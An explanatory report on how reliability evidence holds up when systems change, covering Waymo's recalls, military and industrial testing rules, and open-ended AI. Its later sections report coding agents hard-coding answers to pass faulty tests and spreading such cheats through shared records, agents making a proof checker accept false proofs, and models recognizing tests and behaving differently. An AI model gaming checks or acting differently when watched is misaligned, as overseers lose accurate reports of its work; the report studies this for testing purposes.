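| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | March 2022 to April 20, 2026 | Rare condition |
| Closed freeway lanes, June 2026 | 3,871 | March 2022 to May 19, 2026 | New operating domain |

### School buses

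Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars with the new software sometimes stopped for a school bus and then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. They drove on to get out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

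The feature that made the cars move was older than the fault and caused trouble only in combination with the new predictions. Engineers who checked only the rules for priority vehicles would therefore have found nothing new. Miles driven with earlier releases could not have revealed the problem either. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the federal investigation.

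The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its extended stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected it at the time. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. Waymo's filing gives no location for its first event, so the two may be the same. A video of the Atlanta incident appeared in the news, and NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17.

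That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On October 30 the company decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and the cars received it between November 5 and November 17.

The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or 22 million in the 11 weeks between the two releases. But Waymo did not deploy the August release broadly until mid-September, and it installed the correction gradually, so the cars probably drove about 16 million miles with the faulty software. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, none of which involved a collision. That is 0.75 citations per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes.

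Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure here because most of them contain no school bus. Twelve violations in 1,200 encounters with stopped buses would be a failure rate of 1%, while 12 in 120,000 would be 0.01%. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but the recall filing doesn't contain that number.

The count of violations is also uncertain. The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. The district found the violations only when it reviewed its video after the Atlanta case, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It documented 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, at least seven more than the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault. Some of the others may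 have had different causes or never led to a citation. Any from the first weeks of school probably involved the older software, since few cars had the new release by then.

### Violations after the correction

On November 20 the district complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that in one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because all 19 violations happened by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing it, and the five cars may still have had the old software.

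Later violations are harder to explain. On December 1, after every car had the correction, one passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the total in Austin reached 24 by mid-January.

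Even perfect results from such a test could not have shown much. If the cars had met a stopped bus 100 times in the parking lot without an error, the rule of three would put their failure rate below 3% per encounter. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a month could still commit up to 30 violations. A parking lot also lacks the other traffic of a busy road.

On January 12, 2026, a human contributed to the failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the event in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on a road in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the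 car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

This failure differs from the one in the recall because the car stopped and requested help, as its designers intended, but the help was wrong. Suppose cars request help in one of every ten encounters with a school bus, and assistants give a wrong answer once in 100 requests. If the cars follow every answer, assistants alone cause one violation per 1,000 encounters. A better prediction method would reduce that number only if it made the cars request help less often or reject wrong answers. A reliability demonstration for the service therefore has to include the assistants, their instructions and the screens they use, and a change to any of these can make old evidence less relevant.

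The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account, and its investigation was still open in November 2026. That month NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA has not yet decided what caused them or whether the correction was adequate.

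The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the fleet drove many more miles with the corrected software. It drove roughly 113 million miles between the end of the rollout and June 2026, about seven times as many as with the faulty software. If there were 20 incidents during the faulty period and 30 afterward, the rate per mile would have fallen by 79%. NHTSA keeps the actual total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change. But the later incidents show that correcting the identified fault was not enough to stop the violations.

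### Waymo's reply

Waymo emphasizes that no one was injured, and says in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians and collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. A car that passes a bus illegally but still brakes for a child is much less dangerous than one that doesn't brake. But Austin's 24 violations and the six recorded by Atlanta's schools make only 30 cases, with no known collision. If these were independent trials with the same risk, the rule of three would put the chance of a collision below about 10% per violation.

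The company also said when announcing the recall that its updated software performed better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined to suspend service during school travel times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Human drivers are a low standard, since Austin's district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it installed the cameras.

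Whether Waymo meets that standard depends on how often its cars encounter stopped buses. Austin counted five more Waymo violations between mid-November and mid-January. If that period contained six of the year's 36 school weeks, the district would have recorded about 1,170 illegal passes by all drivers at the usual rate, and Waymo's share would be about 0.4%. Its cars would then have performed better than average only if they made up more than 0.4% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

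In November 2026, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo first opened driverless freeway rides to some public passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on November 12, 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the service was available 24 hours a day. Waymo had prepared for more than a year by carrying employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles" of freeway driving.

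Waymo's freeway miles before the launch were much more relevant than its far larger number of miles on surface streets, but few of them can have involved closed lanes. Suppose Waymo drove 5 million freeway miles before the launch and encountered one closure per 100,000 miles, or 50 in total. Even if its cars had handled all 50 correctly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would still be about 6% per closure.

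The first failure in Waymo's filing happened on April 11, 2026, five months after the launch, when a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

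Twelve of the 13 incidents occurred on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 incidents may be only a few independent failures. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of closures involved or the number of other closures its cars handled correctly. It also mentions "other events" without giving their number.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents, the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or did both. The remedy depends on the cause, because better recognition of cones would not help a car that recognizes them and drives between them anyway. Waymo changed both parts of the software. The update also makes cars slow down when they may be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote assistants more ways to help there.

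The new operating domain is the best explanation for these failures, because the recall covers systems dating back to March 2022 and Waymo does not identify a release that introduced the problem. But an update during the winter could have contributed. The five months without a reported incident also fit an old fault, if few cars encountered closures at first or nobody noticed earlier mistakes.

Waymo began installing the new software on June 16 and returned some cars to freeways on June 25. Passengers in Phoenix could take freeway trips again from July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at no more than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 closures without a failure by then. Despite the recall, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after the incidents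 on U.S. Route 101.

### Flooded roads

The flood recall came after an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No one was injured.

Waymo's filing does not connect the failure to a particular update, and floods deep enough to stop a car are rare on most roads. The location may have mattered too, since San Antonio is not among the five areas in Waymo's published crash comparison. A fleet could drive many millions of miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles without meeting deep water on a fast road. The car's sensors had detected the hazard, so a test could have found the fault only by checking what the car did next.

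On the day of the event, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. These measures reduce the operating domain without demonstrating that the cars can handle floods, and they work only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In May, NHTSA still required the company to describe a permanent remedy.

### How common such faults are

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman argues that the three recalls show a pattern in which Waymo introduced a quick fix, kept operating, and then had more incidents. The filings clearly support this for closed freeway lanes, where the Bay Area incidents followed the measures Waymo took after Phoenix. For school buses, the later violations came after the software correction, although Waymo had not yet announced the recall when the first of them occurred. The flood filing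 describes only one event and no failure of the restrictions that followed, but The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that an earlier software patch had failed to solve the flooding problem.

A recall filing can show that a failure mode existed, but the number of recalls is a poor measure of how often updates or new conditions cause harm. Waymo had installed its school-bus correction in every car 15 days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. If the board had judged the risk too small, the fault might never have appeared in a recall filing. Koopman asks how many other quick fixes the public has not heard about. Recall filings also do not list the updates that caused no problems or the regressions that Waymo caught before release.

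Monitoring also affects which cases become known. Austin had cameras on every school bus and a reason to review the video. A district without cameras could have had as many violations and no record of them. A passenger's video drew attention to the freeway incidents. Differences between cities in the number of reported cases would therefore partly reflect how closely people were watching.

Suppose Waymo had issued 12 releases in a year and the school-bus fault was the only serious regression among them. The estimated chance of a serious regression would be 8% per release, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 38%. With monthly updates, that range would include anything from one bad release in several decades to four or five a year. The estimate also assumes that no other serious regression went unnoticed.

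## How military and industrial operational testing treats changing systems

Waymo discovered the school-bus fault only after the new software was on public roads. Armed forces try to find such problems earlier by having ordinary users operate a system in realistic conditions before it enters service. Armed forces and makers of industrial safety equipment also have written rules about whether old evidence still counts after a system changes.

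### How an operational test works

The US military distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a design against its technical specifications, from operational testing, which measures whether users can carry out their missions with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the conditions for the main operational test, which comes before full production or deployment. The equipment must represent what the military will actually receive, including the intended production software. Trained operators must use it under realistic combat conditions, alongside the other systems it depends on. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would have in real operations, because an engineer who knows the system's weaknesses might avoid triggering them.

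A reliability demonstration assumes these conditions. Suppose operators complete 30 missions without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 9.5% per mission at 95% confidence. If only ten of the missions took place at night, the bound for night missions is 26%. The bound for the current software is also 26% if the developer updated it after the 20th mission, unless the testers have a reason to count the earlier missions. A test therefore needs a frozen configuration, meaning hardware and software that stay the same until the test ends.

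Developers correct problems between tests. The Department of Defense encourages testers to reuse suitable data from earlier tests, but it requires them to review data they have already accepted, in case later hardware or software changes have affected its validity.

Thirty missions are too few to show that failures are rare, but even a small test can expose a bad system. If users fail at 10 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 27% to 73%. According to Federal News Network, operational testers found the military's electronic health record, MHS Genesis, neither effective nor suitable after the Defense Department had installed it at three sites in the Pacific Northwest. Robert Behler, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said he no longer expected "a single point where everything is done" and wanted to test software in operational conditions throughout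 its development.

### The National Academies report

In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, a report on how the Air Force tests AI. It lists several differences between AI systems and older weapons, including that some AI systems keep learning from data after the military fields them, so testing has to continue too. It is also hard to decide which requirements to test a system against if its behavior can change continually.

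For decades, an aircraft that passed its developmental tests moved on to operational ones, and went back if it failed those. The chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) finds no clear division between the two stages for AI, and concludes that the old process fails for the Air Force's AI and software. It agrees with the Pentagon's test office that any substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical AI system needs an operational test before fielding. This "mini-OT" could use a detailed simulation of the system.

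The committee expects the amount of testing to depend on how much an update changes the system, with later versions usually needing less. It bases this partly on Project Maven, a military program that uses AI to analyze imagery. This is a reasonable way to plan for typical updates, but even a small change can cause new failures. A developer might add only 500 images to a training set of 1 million, and the retrained model might miss a vehicle that the previous version identified correctly.

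One Project Maven developer also cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. However, the National Academies committee found that such testing tools mostly measured the accuracy of image-recognition models and did not yet cover the complete systems that contained them. A Pentagon test official told the committee that "How much testing is enough?" was still a critical question for systems that learn.

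### The Defense Department's rules

The Pentagon's test office had no formal guidance on AI when the committee wrote its report in 2023. It issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* in December 2024. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, until test procedures for them mature. Systems that keep producing new behavior will often fall into these two categories.

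The Department of Defense requires test plans for covered systems to specify when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the test. Testers must also identify which aspects of performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. They keep a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can adjust the model to pass it. This set includes examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time.

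A growing test set makes it harder to compare versions. Suppose an old model made 20 errors on 1,000 examples. Testers add 200 difficult examples, and a new model makes 50 errors on the full 1,200. The error rate has risen from 2% to 4.2%, but the new model may still be better. To find out, the testers have to run the old model on the added examples too.

Each program must also decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Testers have to support prompt detection of changes in the incoming data and the ability to return to an earlier version if performance gets worse. The department lets each program set its own numerical thresholds, so two programs could tolerate very different amounts of change before testing again.

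The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires appropriate testing of any change made to an autonomous weapon after its main operational test, to make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also identify new operating states, such as a new search mode, and the test office can require additional tests of each one. If the change alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test. A weapon with ten states has up to 90 transitions, and an eleventh state adds up to 20 more.

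This works well for software whose states the engineers have defined, but a retrained neural network can behave differently without adding a state or a transition. For example, a weapon might still move from searching to tracking as before, but begin to track a kind of vehicle it previously ignored.

*DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, a commentary published by the defense association AFCEA, objects that the directive requires extensive testing after any software change and fails to make room for machine learning. The current text is more flexible, since it calls for "appropriate" testing and recommends automated tools whenever feasible. But it also requires developers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A team that has to correct a dangerous fault within days will have little time to test the correction.

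### What "proven in use" requires

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 lets companies use the operating history of existing software as evidence that it is "proven in use". The standard's statistical method applies only if the failure rate has stayed constant, the new conditions of use match the old ones, and the records include every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a function at safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels. The function must fail less than once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this takes 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. The client has logs of about 100 million hours.

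The surplus can easily disappear. If the logs cover five versions with equal hours, the current version has only 20 million hours. Even if a single version ran the whole time, the records might contain only a quarter of the failures because users often restarted the machine without reporting the failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then be 1.2 per 10 million hours, which is above the limit.

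Ladkin and Littlewood focus on the conditions of use. An operating system has memory, so earlier inputs can affect how it handles later ones. They therefore treat each run, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial whose input is the entire sequence of events and their timing. Almost every sequence will have occurred only once. In their view, past runs count as evidence only if the new application produces exactly the same sequences, and they see no practical way to show that it will.

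This is stricter than the mathematics requires. A sample can represent a population without including every member, as in an opinion poll. But the client still needs evidence that the new application will produce the same mix of sequences as the old ones, and the number of hours in the logs doesn't provide that evidence.

The method is more practical for software that resets itself after each demand, but Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated to assessors that safety software met its reliability requirement. They note that IEC 61508 recommends development methods for software instead of requiring this demonstration.

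After an update, a company can try to discount the old evidence statistically, but it can also repeat some or all of the tests or rely on an agreement about which changes are acceptable.

### Repeating the whole test

Repeating the full test does not require knowing what changed, so it can work for a retrained neural network if the test represents real use and the team can finish it before the next update.

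It is easy to run many tests on a small program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated tests that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran on a control algorithm already in service. The test environment gave the software an input, calculated the correct output from a formal specification, and compared it with the software's output. Each processor core completed 320 tests a second, so a 32-core computer could complete 10,240 a second.

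About 4.61 million correct results give 99% confidence that software fails on less than one input in a million. A computer running 10,240 tests a second would take 7.5 minutes to produce them. If a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals, the same computer could test all 2^27 possible inputs, about 134 million, in 3.6 hours. The operational profile no longer matters once every input has been tested. The team could repeat the test overnight after every update and would not need earlier test results.

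A neural network usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a black-and-white image of 100 pixels has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. Testers therefore have to choose a sample that represents real use, and they need the correct answer for each image in it. Ashmore puts the requirement at 4.61 million tests, or 4.61 million hours for software that runs continuously.

Live tests are slower still. If a weapon received monthly updates, repeating the 30-mission test for each one would take 360 missions a year, yet the results for each version could at best show that its failure rate was below 9.5%.

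### Testing only what the change affects

Engineers can save time with an impact analysis, which identifies the functions a change could affect. They then repeat the tests of those functions to look for regressions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) makes regression testing a standard part of building each release, to protect completed capabilities.

Suppose a program has 200 modules and 10,000 tests. An engineer changes the module that calculates distances and finds that six others use its results. If 350 tests cover those seven modules, the team can safely skip the other 9,650, but only if the engineer has found every dependency. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a dependency of this kind.

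Impact analysis helps little with a retrained neural network. Training can change all of the network's numerical weights at once, and each output depends on many of them, so the analysis would usually identify the whole network as affected. A list of new training examples does not solve the problem, because training can involve chance. The Department of Defense points out in its AI manual that several training runs on the same data may produce different models.

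Testers can instead use differential testing, in which they run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine the cases where the outputs differ. Suppose the versions agree on all of 1 million inputs that represent real use. By the rule of three, they disagree on fewer than 3 inputs per million, at 95% confidence. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is at most 3 per million higher. Testers don't need to know the correct output for any input to reach this conclusion.

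That would be good enough for an image classifier that is allowed one error in 1,000, but not for a function that is allowed only one failure in 10 million uses. Retraining will usually produce some disagreements between the old and new versions, and experts have to judge which version was right. Recorded inputs are less useful for a system that controls its own movement. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the new version would encounter.

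### Accepting changes within agreed limits

A customer or regulator can also decide in advance which changes need no new approval. For autonomous weapons that require approval by senior officials, a Department of Defense directive requires another review if a modified version falls outside the scope of the original review. This can happen when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". Smaller changes still need testing, but not another senior review. The directive does not define "substantially", so somebody has to judge whether a retrained network differs that much without a list of what it now does differently.

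Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including one for systems that change over time. In that template, whether the agreed changes are adequate is a separate question from whether engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly. For example, a team might retrain a network on the agreed data and install it correctly, but still end up with a worse system.

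The agreement could instead limit measured errors, for example by requiring a retrained model to make no more than 5 errors on 500 new examples, or 1%. A model with a true error rate of 2% would still pass about 7% of the time. If the developer submitted ten such models, each tested on new examples, at least one would pass about half the time. The agreement therefore also has to limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

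Limits on what the system can do are easier to maintain when the system is retrained. The department requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended or, if they cannot, to stop or ask the operator. A separate program that retraining does not change could enforce the boundary of that area whatever the neural network has learned, but it could not stop the network from targeting the wrong vehicle within the area.

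## Experiments on AI systems that keep producing new behavior

Military and industrial rules treat a change as a dated event, such as an update or a retraining, after which testers decide which tests to repeat. Some AI systems change their behavior without any such event. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines these open-ended systems precisely enough to compare the definition with the assumptions of a reliability demonstration.

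### Novelty and learnability

In this definition, a system produces a series of artifacts, which could be game strategies, programs or aircraft designs. An observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any fixed t and any later artifact T, there is an even later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
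- Learnability: a longer history always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A one-time demonstration is also a prediction from a fixed history, because testers stop at some point t and apply the result to everything afterward. If the system is novel, testers can predict some later artifacts less and less well from that history. But if the system is also learnable, testers who continue past t will predict later artifacts better than those who stopped.

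A system can meet the definition whether or not continued testing can keep up with it. The error formulas T − t and T² − t² both satisfy the two conditions. If testers always stay ten artifacts behind the system, their error stays at 10 under the first formula but grows under the second, from 1,900 for the 100th artifact to 19,900 for the 1,000th.

New behavior does not necessarily make a system less reliable. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because its strategies kept surprising human experts as training continued, and the new strategies could beat even players who had studied the earlier ones.

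Random variation does not invalidate a reliability demonstration either. A television showing static never repeats a picture, but an observer soon learns the overall pattern, so Hughes and colleagues do not count it as open-ended. A bound on how often more than 60% of the screen is white would remain valid as long as the static continued. But if somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures are novel but not learnable, and even continued testing would not help predict what the next channel will show.

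*TerraLingua* (2026) found a similar difference among language-model agents that shared a simulated world and left artifacts for one another. Under two of the experimental conditions, the agents produced more novel artifacts, but these were simpler and reflected noise more than a buildup of earlier ideas. Counting novel outputs is therefore a poor way to measure how far a system has moved from what testers examined. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead proposes the criterion of whether a learner must keep acquiring information at a steady rate to keep improving. Testers of such a system would presumably need a steady supply of new information too.

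Many systems are open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues mention AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty leveled off after about a month of training. Testers could start a useful reliability record once a system stops changing, but a long period without new behavior can mislead them about whether it has stopped.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three players in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward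 for using objects. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, and each new strategy by one team gave the other a new problem to solve.

| Strategy | Games played in training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | About 100 million |
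| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | Later still |

These figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model took 132 million games to begin locking the ramps away, which they expected to be the last strategy. Much later, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. OpenAI wrote in its account of the experiment that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

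Just before the seekers learned to surf, an assessor could have had a record of 380 million games without surfing. By the rule of three, the rate of surfing would then be below one in 127 million games. Counting only the 270 million games since the hiders learned to lock away the ramps gives a limit of one in 90 million. If seekers later surfed in just 1% of games, the rate would be 900,000 times the second limit.

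A few seekers probably rode boxes by accident before they learned to surf, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent has already tried. But even ten accidental rides in 380 million games would give an upper bound on the rate of one in 22 million games. In practice nobody would have counted them, because nobody had thought to look for surfing.

Before this quiet period, the longest wait for a new strategy was 75 million games, so after 200 million games without one, an assessor might reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

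The calculation failed because the agents kept changing during these training games, and it treated games by many different versions of them as trials of a single system. It would have been valid if the researchers had stopped both teams from learning during the games. Three million games without surfing would then show, at 95% confidence, that those seekers surfed in fewer than one game in a million against those hiders. Later training would not make that result wrong, but the result would not apply to the agents it produced.

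Frozen agents also coped fairly well with modest changes to the game. Baker and colleagues took agents that had trained with one to three hiders and tested them with four to six hiders, or with a third and fourth ramp added. The hiders' average score fell only gradually. An average score is a poor measure of rare exploits, but this result is some evidence that a fixed agent does not fail as soon as conditions go beyond those it trained on.

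A simpler training run would have been a poor guide to what the agents eventually learned. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the team sizes, boxes and starting positions, only two of the six strategies appeared. They think the full arena is too limited to produce a seventh strategy, but they had earlier thought it too limited to produce a fifth.

### Agents that copy their teammates

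Developers usually fix a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model is not open-ended for an observer who can learn the patterns in its training data. They allow for an exception because a model's output also depends on its context, the text it receives while working. An agent's context can include its own earlier work and that of other agents, and it can keep changing while the weights stay fixed.

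In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how much the work of other agents affects reward hacking. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told the agents not to write special code for particular test inputs and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such special code to pass the faulty test.

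When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In this record, an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in every case.

A test of lone agents would therefore badly underestimate how often a team cheats. Consider a team of 16 in which each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and the automatic check accepts every cheat. Any given agent has 15 teammates, so the chance that at least one of them cheated is 1 − 0.93^15, or 66%. If agents then behave as in Vaid's experiment, the expected cheating rate in the second round is

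0.66 × 94% + 0.34 × 4% = 64%.

Two assumptions of a reliability demonstration fail here. Agents tested alone never encounter a teammate's accepted cheat, so the test has a different operational profile from later use. The outcomes are also not independent, because one agent's failure makes its teammates more likely to fail.

Small details of the context had large effects. Lone agents who were told that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any working cheat, accepted or not, shows an agent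 how to pass.

The change in behavior did not always last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. The cheating rate was 70% among those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem and 32% among those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, reaching 30% when nobody posted warnings, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. So clearing the context can restore much of the original behavior, but not in an agent whose weights have changed.

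Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If these were independent trials, its cheating rate in that situation would be below 3.5% at 95% confidence. But most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems repeated six times each. If repeating a problem adds no new information, there are only 14 trials, and the bound rises to 19%. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

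Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that honest code could not pass. Ordinary work may offer much less temptation to cheat. Similar cases have occurred outside these experiments, though. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs, and others came across the results in a shared library that stored every accepted proof. In another incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread in that case, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

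Testers can deal with some of this by treating the whole team as the system and counting each complete run, started with an empty record, as one trial. About 300 runs without a cheat would put the failure rate below 1% per run. For teams of 16 working over three rounds, that takes 14,400 agent sessions, fewer than Vaid used. The result would apply only if real teams also start with an empty record, because a team that keeps its shared library for months has a history that none of the test runs reproduced.

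### Models that recognize tests

Testers can add teammates and shared records to a test, but they cannot easily hide that it is a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test record will understate its failure rate in use, even if its weights never change and the tasks look the same to a human.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, which suggests that a new release may recognize tests that its predecessor mistook for real use. The scores also depended partly on which model wrote the real conversations,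 and Li and colleagues corrected for this.

This measures what models can do when asked, but there is also evidence that they recognize tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting the cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test gives only a lower limit on how often models recognize one.

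It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The difference might arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks are easier to recognize as tests and easier to refuse. In one episode the model reasoned that the situation was a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. It suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's thoughts about being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model might also behave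 worse in a test because it realizes that nothing there has real consequences.

The effect on a demonstration depends on the share of tests that the model recognizes. Call this share a, and assume the worst case, in which the model never fails a test it recognizes. If its failure rate in use is F, and it fails unrecognized tests at the same rate, its average failure rate in testing is (1 − a)F. A clean record of n tests then gives

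F < 3 / ((1 − a)n).

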